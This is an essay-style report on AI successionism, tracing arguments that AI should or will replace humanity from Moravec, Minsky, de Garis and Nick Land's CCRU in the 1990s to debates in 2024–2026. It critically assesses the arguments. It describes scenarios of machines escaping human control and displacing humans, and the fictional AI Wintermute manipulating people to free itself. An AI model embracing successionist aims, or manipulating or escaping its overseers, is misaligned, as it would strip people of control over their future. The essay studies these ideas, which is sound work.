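# AI successionism since the 2010s and its roots in the 1990s

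## What is AI successionism?

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the leading form of life or mind. The successors would be AI systems that were never human. Replacement can mean that humans die out, or that they live on but lose all control over the world and their own place in it.

The idea predates current AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote books in the 1980s and 1990s about a paradise of intelligent machines, which Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares to religious stories of upheaval followed by a new Eden. In Britain in the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a force uniquely suited to ending the human species and creating an artificial superintelligence, according to Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and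 Loving It* (2026). The view gained ground again from the 2010s, this time among people close to AI development. Sigal Samuel's account in Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), begins in 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism. Ten years later, she found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a New York symposium on the subject, though their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the view.

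Both sides of the argument use a few technical terms. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) points out in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that an aligned AI could obey an owner who does not care whether humanity survives. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, as most people think a dog's do and a thermostat's do not. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. A mind's substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for the fastest possible development of AI. When he writes that e/acc "has no particular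 allegiance to the biological substrate", he means that minds need not be made of living cells to matter.

### Five claims that people run together

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Those three adjectives belong to quite different claims, and a person can accept one without the others. There are at least five to keep apart:

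1. Succession will happen.
2. Nobody can stop it.
3. It would be acceptable.
4. It would be good.
5. People should work to bring it about.

Nearly everyone believes that they will die, but hardly anyone concludes that they should die sooner. A reader commenting on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* made this comparison with AI succession, and added that people often cope with death by calling it natural or meaningful. The same habit may partly explain why people go from believing that AI succession is coming to believing that it is good, but it doesn't justify that conclusion.

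In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to favour AIs, but he rejects the conclusion that they are humanity's "rightful heir". He argues that evolution does not work for the good of a species. It produces arms races that waste resources and cause suffering, and it punishes complete altruism. He concludes that an unrestrained contest would be bad for the AIs as well, and he wants people to intervene.

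A person can also believe that nobody can stop the process and still dislike it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected superintelligence to end human control for good. He thought it was too late to prevent this and told her it was "not my preferred outcome", though he feared it less than everyone dying. He is nonetheless helping to build the technology, which shows that people's stated preferences may tell us little about the effects of their work.

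The claim that it would be acceptable for AIs to replace humanity is easily confused with the stronger claim that it would be good. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an argument for the weaker claim. Most catastrophes that could end humanity would also end civilisation, but if AIs displaced humans, a civilisation would continue under their control and might spread between galaxies. The loss of humanity would therefore not necessarily be the loss of all future moral value. If the AIs felt nothing and had no moral status, however, their civilisation might contain nobody for whom anything went well. Even if they had moral status, the argument would show only that something of value could survive us, not that the world would be better without us.

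Someone who thinks succession could be good may still refuse to work for it now. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending a modest claim, that some form of succession may one day be desirable, and then relying on a much bolder one, that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. He accepts that a wiser humanity might choose some handover after reflection, but he does not think people today are in any position to make that choice.

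Inevitability is no better as a reason to act. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, people can change only when it happens or what kind of AI takes over. Anyone who argues for hurrying must therefore show that earlier succession is better or that hurrying produces a better successor. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), a former believer, rejects the conclusion but still finds much of the argument compelling, particularly the point that nothing in physics or engineering guarantees human superiority over machines.

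People who welcome succession disagree about whether it matters what succeeds us. *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, interprets e/acc as valuing more intelligence in the cosmos for its own sake and accepting whatever that intelligence produces. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, instead wants a "worthy successor", his term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humans should gladly let it determine the future. Unlike the first view, Faggella's gives people a reason to halt a project that would not produce a worthy successor. People who set such conditions can still be successionists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction while remaining open to digital species taking our place.

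### Replacement and merger

A different hope is that humans will continue by merging with machines, through implants or by running their minds on computers. *The Merge*, a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one of the best-known statements of this idea. Altman reported that people in Silicon Valley mostly expected the merger to happen between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, because people took instructions from their phones, social media feeds determined how they felt, and they in turn kept improving the algorithms. "This probably cannot be stopped", he wrote, and he said superhuman AI was going to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first.

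His argument for merger is about conflict. Suppose two species both want to be the dominant one. Only one of them can have what it wants, so they will clash. It would be better to have a single team whose members all care about each other's well-being, and Altman therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was for humanity to act as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do.)

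Altman made a forecast, doubted that anyone could prevent it, and looked for a way for humans to remain part of the future, so his position is not successionism. Musk used the same metaphor on 5 October 2026, when he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reports that many people took Musk to be endorsing replacement, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. One post is weak evidence of a worked-out view, but Musk did describe the role that Altman had hoped humanity would avoid as a success.

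Within hours, Alex Hudson (2017) pointed out in *We're not in the merge* that Altman's argument assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. The prospect of conflict gives humans a motive to merge, but it gives a superintelligence much less of one if it expects to win. Altman was also vague about what counts as merging. His examples included both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, but friends remain separate, and his argument requires the two parties to become one. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives merging a clearer purpose, which is to avoid handing over control. It presents merging as one of the breakthroughs that humans may need to keep a collective grasp on the world.

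Some critics think "merger" with AI is a euphemism for replacement. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, even the good outcome Altman describes would mean the extinction of our species. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* argues that uploaded minds would differ so much from biological humans that we would class them as a new species. They would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits at will, until the boundaries between individuals blurred.

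This seems right as a point about biology, since there would be no *Homo sapiens* if everyone became software. Whether anyone would have died depends on whether an upload is the same person as the human it came from. If it is only a copy, universal uploading would kill everyone, and the critics would be literally right. If the person continues, the species would end without anyone dying. Cochlear implants and pacemakers don't raise this question, so "merger" is too broad a term to approve or condemn as a whole.

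Over drinks after the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that he looked forward to humans merging with AI, and that only a select group would make it through. For everyone left out, such a merger could be hard to tell from replacement. A researcher from a major AI company, sitting beside her, was content for no humans to survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

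### The name, and the quarrel over it

Critch introduced the term "successionism" in October 2024 "for lack of a better term", though others may have used the word earlier. He used it to describe the attitude of someone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts that. He thought people could come to this attitude out of selfishness, loyalty to their own group, short-sightedness, or hatred of humanity. Others might sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, for love of an artificial partner, or because they see AIs as our children. Several of these motives require no theory about the worth of machines, so an executive who wants this year's profits and does not care what follows could also be a successionist.

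Samuel uses the term for a more committed group. They think that AI is our rightful heir and could become our moral superior, that it is wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values, and that we should hand over the world even "if that means we go extinct." She calls the term relatively new, and not everyone at the symposium accepted it. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human species. Others called for descendants that move beyond humanity altogether, a position known as posthumanism.

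*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) objects to the label because of those neighbouring groups. Torres argues that the label draws attention to people who want newly built AIs to displace us and hides a larger group who want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Many in this larger group strongly oppose AI successionism. Torres still sees the two groups as disagreeing, within a shared outlook, about which kind of extinction is best, and prefers to call that outlook "pro-extinctionism".

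Torres divides the programme into two steps, which are to create or become a posthuman species and then to let that species replace humanity. Torres grants that one can accept the first step and reject the second, and calls this the "coexistence view", but thinks it is hopeless in practice because once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be useless to them and would still use up resources, so humans would not last long.

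Most people described as AI successionists would reject the label. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that Thiel hesitated for an awkwardly long time, said yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" (TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*). On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation finds this hard to reconcile with his earlier enthusiasm for uploading. An advocate of merger would say there is no conflict, because a person who chooses to change has not been replaced.

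Advocates of coexistence can also reply that posthumans' treatment of ordinary humans would depend on what the posthumans valued, and that Torres's prediction assumes they would value usefulness above all. Even if the prediction is correct, it would show that the coexistence view is naive, and perhaps dangerous, but not that its holders want humanity to die out. They deny having the aim that the term "pro-extinctionism" implies, and they dispute that their view would lead to extinction. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* makes a similar complaint about "TESCREAL", an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a loosely connected set of Silicon Valley beliefs, including transhumanism. It asks whether the label is informative.

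Torres is right that people can reject AI successionism without wanting to keep biological humanity as it is, and some of its opponents in Silicon Valley do not want this. The narrower word "successionism" can obscure that point, but it is still the better name for the view that AIs which were never human may take our place, because it leaves open whether advocates of merger are making the same mistake.

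### Timeline, 1988 to 2026

- 1988: Hans Moravec publishes *Mind Children*, his book on intelligent machines as humanity's offspring.
- 1995: The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit forms at the University of Warwick around Sadie Plant and Nick Land.
- 1999: Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.
- 2012: Larry Page recruits Kurzweil to Google, according to The Nation.
- 2015: Page accuses Musk of speciesism, by the date that Vox gives.
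- 2015: Way of the Future, an attempt at a religion of AI, begins, by the date in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.
- December 2017: Altman's "The Merge" appears, and Hudson replies.
- 2022: Effective accelerationism begins online.
- March 2023: Hendrycks argues that natural selection favours AIs and that humans should resist it.
- 2023: The AI scientist Richard Sutton gives a talk titled "AI Succession".
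- 12 October 2024: Critch publishes his essay on "successionism".
- June 2025: Thiel hesitates over whether the human race should survive, then says yes.
- September 2025: Faggella holds his "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York.
- October 2025: Kulveit publishes his account of why successionist ideas may spread.
- 1 May 2026: Altman writes that OpenAI does not want to build entities that replace people.
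- 28 May 2026: Samuel's article on AI successionists appears in Vox.
- 11 June 2026: The philosopher Vincent Lê revisits Land's ideas in the magazine *Aeon*, as Science and Culture reports.
- 5 October 2026: Musk posts about the "biological bootloader".
- 6 October 2026: Torres objects to the term "AI successionism".
- 11 November 2026: Teslo reports the lab employee's resignation to human disempowerment.
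- 14 November 2026: Shapiro explains why he no longer believes that AI should succeed humanity.

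## What was the 1990s case for machine successors?

In the 1990s the case for machine successors came mostly from people who built robots and AI programs. Hans Moravec, who helped establish the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, made it in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in several essays between them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, contributed an article to *Scientific American* in 1994. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build an artificial brain, wrote from 1989 onward about "artilects", his short form of "artificial intellects", and gathered these ideas in *The Artilect War* (2005).

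Five arguments recur in their work. Some are reasons to expect succession, and others are reasons to accept or welcome it. All five depend on the assumption that machines will become at least as intelligent as people, and Moravec tried to calculate when that would happen.

### The hardware extrapolation

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and computer vision programs did a similar job. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which gave him two figures:

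- **Retina:** 1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- **Whole brain:** about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine just to imitate one person. He therefore asked when the same power would cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s. By the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

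Moravec's estimate for the brain could easily be wrong. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is unusually specialised tissue, and that the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, might have much more computing power. He thought Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. But he also cited neuron counts that make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, which would lower the figure to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. He separately estimated 10 billion MIPS, based on signals between groups of neurons. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he had put the brain at ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of his 1998 figure.

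With exponential growth, however, even large errors shift the date by years and not by centuries. Moravec put the power available to an individual AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Starting from there, the hardware arrives in these years:

| Power needed to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS (Moravec, 1993) | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
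| 100 million MIPS (Moravec, 1998) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg, 1998) | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by only ten to twenty years. Moravec's prediction of "before 2030" also left some margin for error, since computing power that doubled every year would have reached his target around 2016.

Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case their close match was what he would expect from his estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a different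 guess would have supported a different estimate.

The more serious doubt is whether fast hardware is enough. Moravec argued that AI had stalled because its researchers were stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that results had come quickly once they had more. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that everyone knew to be limited by speed. Many AI researchers had chosen other problems, which they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs had. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both great speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He expected engineers to get there by trial and error, as evolution had. This is a reason for optimism, but his calculation only estimates when the hardware might become affordable,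 and machine intelligence could arrive much later.

Moravec changed his forecast for humanlike machines more than once. He told the writer Charles Platt that in the 1970s he had thought human equivalence possible by the mid-1980s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) wrote that his first book "rescheduled" human equivalence for $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. In 2009 he thought closing the gap in computing power would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because costs were falling more slowly. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for that slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier estimates.

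### Argument 1: machines are our offspring

Humans pass on culture as well as genes. Intelligent machines would not have our genes, but they would inherit our culture because we would design and teach them. If culture is the most important part of what we pass on, the machines are our heirs, and people do not normally think it a tragedy when their heirs outlive them. Succession would therefore be acceptable, and perhaps something to be proud of.

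This is the argument behind the title of *Mind Children*. In the book, Moravec forecast a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth), and he insisted that this would not be oblivion. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered his own question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them", and borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" to avoid doing so.

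Moravec's ideas appalled many readers. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile of Moravec for Wired, Platt reported that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose had twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". Platt himself objected that the machines would eventually escape our control and bring about our demise. Moravec said he did not consider it a demise, because the robots would be a continuation of us and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. He added that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect us, because they might have enough computing power to reconstruct past human societies in full detail.

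The comparison with children leaves out how the adults die. Parents grow old whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec told Platt that humanity would not last long once superintelligent machines in space wanted to use the Earth. There would also be no further human generations, so the machines would have to inherit much of what we value to make up for the loss. Moravec gave reasons to doubt that they would keep it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), robot companies that lose touch with Earth redesign themselves, and the laws humans built into them matter less and less. He still expected most of them to remain decent, because a reputation for trustworthiness would be very useful to beings that live for ever and remember everyone they deal with. That may be true among equals, but the machines would have less reason to be decent to humans, who would have little to trade.

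### Argument 2: competition makes the handover unavoidable

Moravec thought technological progress was literally a form of evolution. Businesses that use better machines beat those that don't, and customers buy better robots when they are offered them. Nobody can abandon the process, because without modern technology "most of us would starve". If this is true, control will pass to machines through millions of separate decisions, whatever any one person wants. He told Platt that people like himself had as much influence as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

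Moravec described four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The first, from 2000 to 2010, would have the brainpower of a reptile and no more personality than a washing machine. The second would learn from reward and punishment, and the third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world before trying them. The fourth, from 2030 to 2040, would reason as well as humans and then design its own successors. No one would ever have to decide to hand over the world. For example, a family would buy a cleaning robot, then upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that talks like a person and seems to understand them.

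This argument supports the claim that succession will happen, not that it would be good. It is also weaker than the boulder image suggests, because Moravec's own forecast includes decades of successful regulation. Voters tax the robot companies, build laws into their software, and have companies broken up when they grow too large. Competition becomes uncontrollable only in space, where a company might go bankrupt and leave behind a research station full of robots that can repair and copy themselves. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". A society able to regulate its robots that closely might also be able to forbid such stations or require an off switch. When Platt pressed him on whether the rules would hold, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever does,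 which would hardly be true if the outcome were already settled.

### Argument 3: intelligence matters, whatever carries it

The third argument is that a machine could have everything that makes a human mind valuable. On this view, a brain thinks because of what its parts do and how they work together. Artificial parts could in principle do the same jobs, and a mind needs nothing that only living tissue can supply. What a machine is made of would therefore be no reason to value it less.

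Moravec was making a version of this argument in high school. He asked a fellow student to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with man-made components that had the same function, and to say when the humanness would disappear. Minsky thought philosophers who denied that machines could understand or feel were assuming what they set out to prove, the existence of a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. In his view, people think well because their brains represent the same thing in several ways and switch to another when one fails. The computers of 1994 usually had only one representation and broke down when it failed, a design difference that engineers could remove.

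Minsky also thought that a human mind held less information than people imagine. In memory experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, nobody could learn and retain more than about 2 bits of information a second over an extended period. At that rate, someone who studied for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky admitted that the experiments did not much resemble real life.

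The argument works best for the case that Moravec described as a schoolboy, in which the new parts copy the old ones exactly. It is much less clear what the argument implies about a machine with a completely different design. Moravec answered that if a robot seems to be conscious and claims to be, we cannot prove that it is not. But we cannot prove that it is, either, and people deciding whether to hand over the world would need more certainty than that.

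Moravec relied on a view about what is worth having in the universe, because even a proof that machines can be conscious would not show that it is good to have more of them, or better to have them than us. He looked forward to a time when intelligent machines would have converted "coarse physical nature" into "fine-grained purposeful thought" and almost everything that happened would mean something. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", though plenty of people would say yes.

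### Argument 4: the cosmos needs minds that can leave Earth

Earth will not be habitable forever. Moravec mentioned ice ages, incurable diseases, an unstable sun and a collision with a comet, and he thought we would sooner or later face something we could not deal with. Human bodies are badly suited to living anywhere else. Machines do not need air or gravity, and they can run on sunlight. So if intelligence is to last, it must move to bodies that can survive in space, which gives us a reason to build them.

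Moravec thought that a small "seed" colony of robots could land on an asteroid, use local materials and sunlight to build a factory, and grow to almost any size, all at fairly low cost. The people de Garis called Cosmists wanted to build artilects for a reason closer to religion. His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* describes their belief that creating the next dominant species is humanity's destiny.

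Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that people should work toward machine successors. But it only supports having some minds away from Earth as insurance, and humans could stay at home while machines spread through the galaxy. It is also in tension with Moravec's own forecast, in which the machines sent into space to keep intelligence alive eventually return and displace the humans. Anyone who wants insurance against a comet would have to compare the risk of an impact with the risk of being displaced by the machines.

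### Argument 5: humans can retire in comfort

The last argument was meant to reassure people that losing their economic role would benefit them. Robots would produce far more than everyone needed, voters would tax the robot companies and share out the money, and people would be happy without jobs.

Moravec saw that as robots replaced human workers, wealth would pile up with the companies and their owners, because robots do not spend money on things like haircuts and theatre tickets. He expected the majority to vote to change this. In the United States, they could gradually lower the social security retirement age until people received a pension from birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". As evidence that people can live well without working much, he cited the oil-rich Gulf states and hunter-gatherers, who in a good climate could feed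 themselves for days with an afternoon's work. According to Wired's *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (1998), *Robot* also argues that work as we know it began with agriculture and that we will be glad to be rid of it.

All this depends on humans remaining in charge. Only humans ever get to vote in Moravec's future, and he had "few qualms" about holding even very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy serving. Someone who accepts Argument 3 should find this troubling, since a machine whose mind matters as much as ours would be a slave even if it were content. The human pensioners are not fully in control either, because companies competing for their business would understand human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". The retirement is also only temporary, since Moravec expected machines from space to take over in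 the end, though he assured readers that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

### War, or joining the machines

De Garis also expected the machines to come, but he did not expect people to give way to them peacefully. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that twenty-first-century politics would center on who or what should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the subject. He gave the name Terrans to the opponents of artilects, who fear that such machines might one day regard humans as pests and exterminate them. His later paper *The Artilect War* forecasts a war between Cosmists and Terrans late in the twenty-first century that kills billions of people. According to a contributor to the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, de Garis was nonetheless trying to build an AI from reprogrammable chips that simulated neurons.

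His casualty figure is a guess about a war over machines that do not exist, but his disagreement with Moravec is still important because it concerns Argument 2. Moravec assumed that people would accept each better robot as it came along, and told Platt that those who disliked progress would "get used to it". If a large part of humanity would rather fight, the handover is a political question with an uncertain outcome. Moravec's remedy was to keep the two sides apart. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave the Earth, with a severance payment to set up a home in space. This would do little to reassure Terrans, since the machines could return.

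A third camp in the later paper, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Many Extropians, the organised transhumanists of the decade, shared this ambition, and self-transformation was one of the movement's declared principles. They were also familiar with the idea that machines might replace humans. Finney told the Extropians' mailing list about de Garis's ideas in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* in August 1997, and described artilects as "arguably our replacements". Some people outside the movement also hoped to join the machines. Moravec had compared computer progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills and proposed that we build arks, and in 1999 a reader of his paper wrote in to ask how to board one and how best to achieve "virtual immortality".

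Minsky mostly favored self-transformation, which this report calls merger. He wanted people to replace their failing organs, extend their brains with new devices, and eventually replace every part, so that they could live as long as they liked. When he tried the idea on general audiences, at least three-quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, but his scientist friends could think of uses for many centuries. Moravec tried to allow for both possibilities. In 1993, three decades before Faggella's campaign, he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor", or else transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view".

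Moravec could promise the Extropians very little about their own survival. In the solar system he imagined, former humans and former companies compete for matter and energy, and more advanced neighbours are likely to eat any that fall behind. He thought this might be the usual fate of people who stayed too long on Earth before converting.

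## What did the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit think would succeed humanity?

Moravec meant his forecast to reassure people. In the same decade, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at the University of Warwick in England imagined a similar ending but offered no reassurance. Most of its members were research students in their twenties who read philosophy and science fiction, went to raves, and wrote a mixture of theory and fiction. Nick Land, the philosopher who came to lead them, thought capitalism itself would succeed humanity once markets and computers had combined into a machine intelligence that no longer needed people. Others in the group had different answers, and several cared more about escaping the category of "human" than about what would come after humans.

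### A research centre that officially never existed

Sadie Plant founded the CCRU in 1995. She had written her doctorate on the Situationists, radical theorists who influenced the Paris riots of 1968, and was teaching cultural studies in Birmingham when Warwick offered her a research fellowship and the promise of her own centre. The music critic Simon Reynolds (2009) reports in *Renegade Academia*, an article he wrote in 1999 and later posted online, that many of her Birmingham students came with her. She was already collaborating with Land, a philosophy lecturer at Warwick. In the first year they ran reading groups, a seminar called Afro-Futures, and a conference where DJ sessions alternated with talks.

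Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished approving the centre, and Land directed it for its last year at Warwick. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that the CCRU had never officially existed, although an office about 50 metres from his own had its name on the door. Some students suspected a conspiracy. Benjamin blamed unfinished paperwork, which is more plausible and fits the dates, but the department also did not regard much of the group's work as philosophy. One philosopher challenged Suzanne Livingston's doctoral research by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism, and Land's writing did not count towards the department's assessment of its publications. Land resigned in 1998, and the group moved to an office in nearby Leamington Spa.

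Besides Livingston, the members included Mark Fisher, Anna Greenspan and Steve Goodman, who also made music as Kode9. The critic Kodwo Eshun was an associate. The group published its work in bundles of five pamphlets and called each bundle a "swarm". The reprint, CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024), includes Land's essay "Meltdown" alongside pieces on hip-hop, Michel Foucault and African mathematics.

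They also performed, and for Reynolds they set up three cassette players around a chair. One repeated a cycle of words like a spell, another played a woman reading a prose poem in a flat voice, and the third played a human voice with all the vowels removed. At a conference in 1996, Land lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry in what one listener called a "demon voice", according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). Jungle, a fast style of electronic dance music, played in the background.

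### Capitalism as runaway feedback

Land's theory begins with feedback, in which the result of a process affects what the process does next. Negative feedback keeps a system steady. If a room is 4 degrees too warm and its thermostat removes half the excess every ten minutes, the excess falls to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5, and the room settles at the chosen temperature.

Positive feedback pushes a system further and further from where it started. If a factory owner with 100 machines uses her profits to buy 10 per cent more every year, she has 110 after one year, 121 after two and about 1,080 after twenty-five, and nothing in the process stops the growth.

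Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, valued negative feedback and regarded runaway processes as a danger. Plant and Land favored runaway processes. In a passage that synthetic zerø's *Fanged Noumena* (2019) reproduces, Land called a process "cybernegative" if it suppresses difference and moves toward equilibrium, and "cyberpositive" if it reinforces difference and escapes equilibrium.

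Capitalism was Land's main example of a cyberpositive process. Profits pay for machines, the machines make more profit, and owners who stop investing lose out to competitors. The process also wears away whatever slows it down, such as traditions, borders and family obligations. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari called this "deterritorialization". For example, a villager who leaves the family farm for a factory job exchanges lifelong ties to relatives and a place for a contract that either side can end. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further and "accelerate the process", and Land wanted to accelerate it.

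Land also treated the process as intelligent. Markets adjust prices and production without a central planner, and in *Machinic Desire* (1993) he described them as the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, meaning an intelligence at work inside it. When companies hand more decisions to computers, more of that intelligence moves into machines.

People are only temporary parts of this system. Companies count human labour as a cost and buy machines to reduce it, so each improvement removes some people from it. In "CyberGothic", another essay from the period, Land admitted that machines could not yet reproduce themselves and so remained "locked into parasitic dependence upon human social processes". If he was right, humans are safe only until machines can build, power and repair one another.

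Land found the same story in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). A rich family owns an AI called Wintermute, one half of a more powerful mind that people have divided for safety. Wintermute manipulates the human characters into launching a virus program that reunites it with the other half. The *Editors' Introduction* (Mackay and Brassier, 2011) to Land's collected writings describes the plot as an astonishingly complete match for his theory.

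The weakest step in Land's argument is from positive feedback to intelligence. A forest fire is a positive feedback process, because each burning tree heats the next, but a fire does not solve problems or want anything. Markets are a better candidate because they do solve problems, yet thousands of companies that each seek a profit need not add up to one agent with a plan. Positive feedback also tends to run out, as when a fire reaches a river or a factory owner runs short of customers or electricity. Land needed a reason to think capitalism would overcome every such limit, and he mostly pointed to the empires it had outlasted, from the Holy Roman Empire to the Soviet bloc.

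### An invasion from the future

In the best-known sentence of *Machinic Desire*, Land claims that what looks to us like the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to assemble itself from "its enemy's resources", meaning ours. In his account, the intelligence does not exist yet but is already arranging the conditions for its own construction, much as the machines in the *Terminator* films send an assassin back in time to secure their victory.

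Taken literally, this is backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Land gave no evidence that this happens. On a more modest reading, expecting something can help bring it about. For example, an investor who expects powerful AI pays for a chip factory, and the factory makes powerful AI more likely. This doesn't require backward causation, because she is acting on an expectation she has now, which might turn out to be wrong.

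The group called an idea that works in this way a "hyperstition", a fiction that makes itself real. Its definition began with an "element of effective culture that makes itself real" and went on to include a "call to the Old Ones", the monstrous gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Something similar happens in a bank run, when a false rumour that a bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money and the bank then fails. According to Mackay and Brassier, Land thought cyberpunk novels had this kind of power because they made readers anticipate a future so intensely that it changed what they did in the present. He wanted his own essays to do the same.

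Stories about technology influence the people who build it. But most fictions never come true, and the idea of hyperstition gives us no way to tell in advance which ones will. Anyone can pick out the successes afterwards and credit them with making themselves come true.

The CCRU also applied the idea to itself. In *Communique One* (CCRU, 1998), a message to Reynolds, its members claimed that the unit "retrochronically triggers itself" from October 1995, as if it had reached back in time to cause its own beginning. In the version Reynolds quotes, the unit used Plant as a "screen" and fed on graduate students. This was a joke about a small university group, but it has the same structure as Land's theory of capitalism.

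### From "Circuitries" to "Meltdown"

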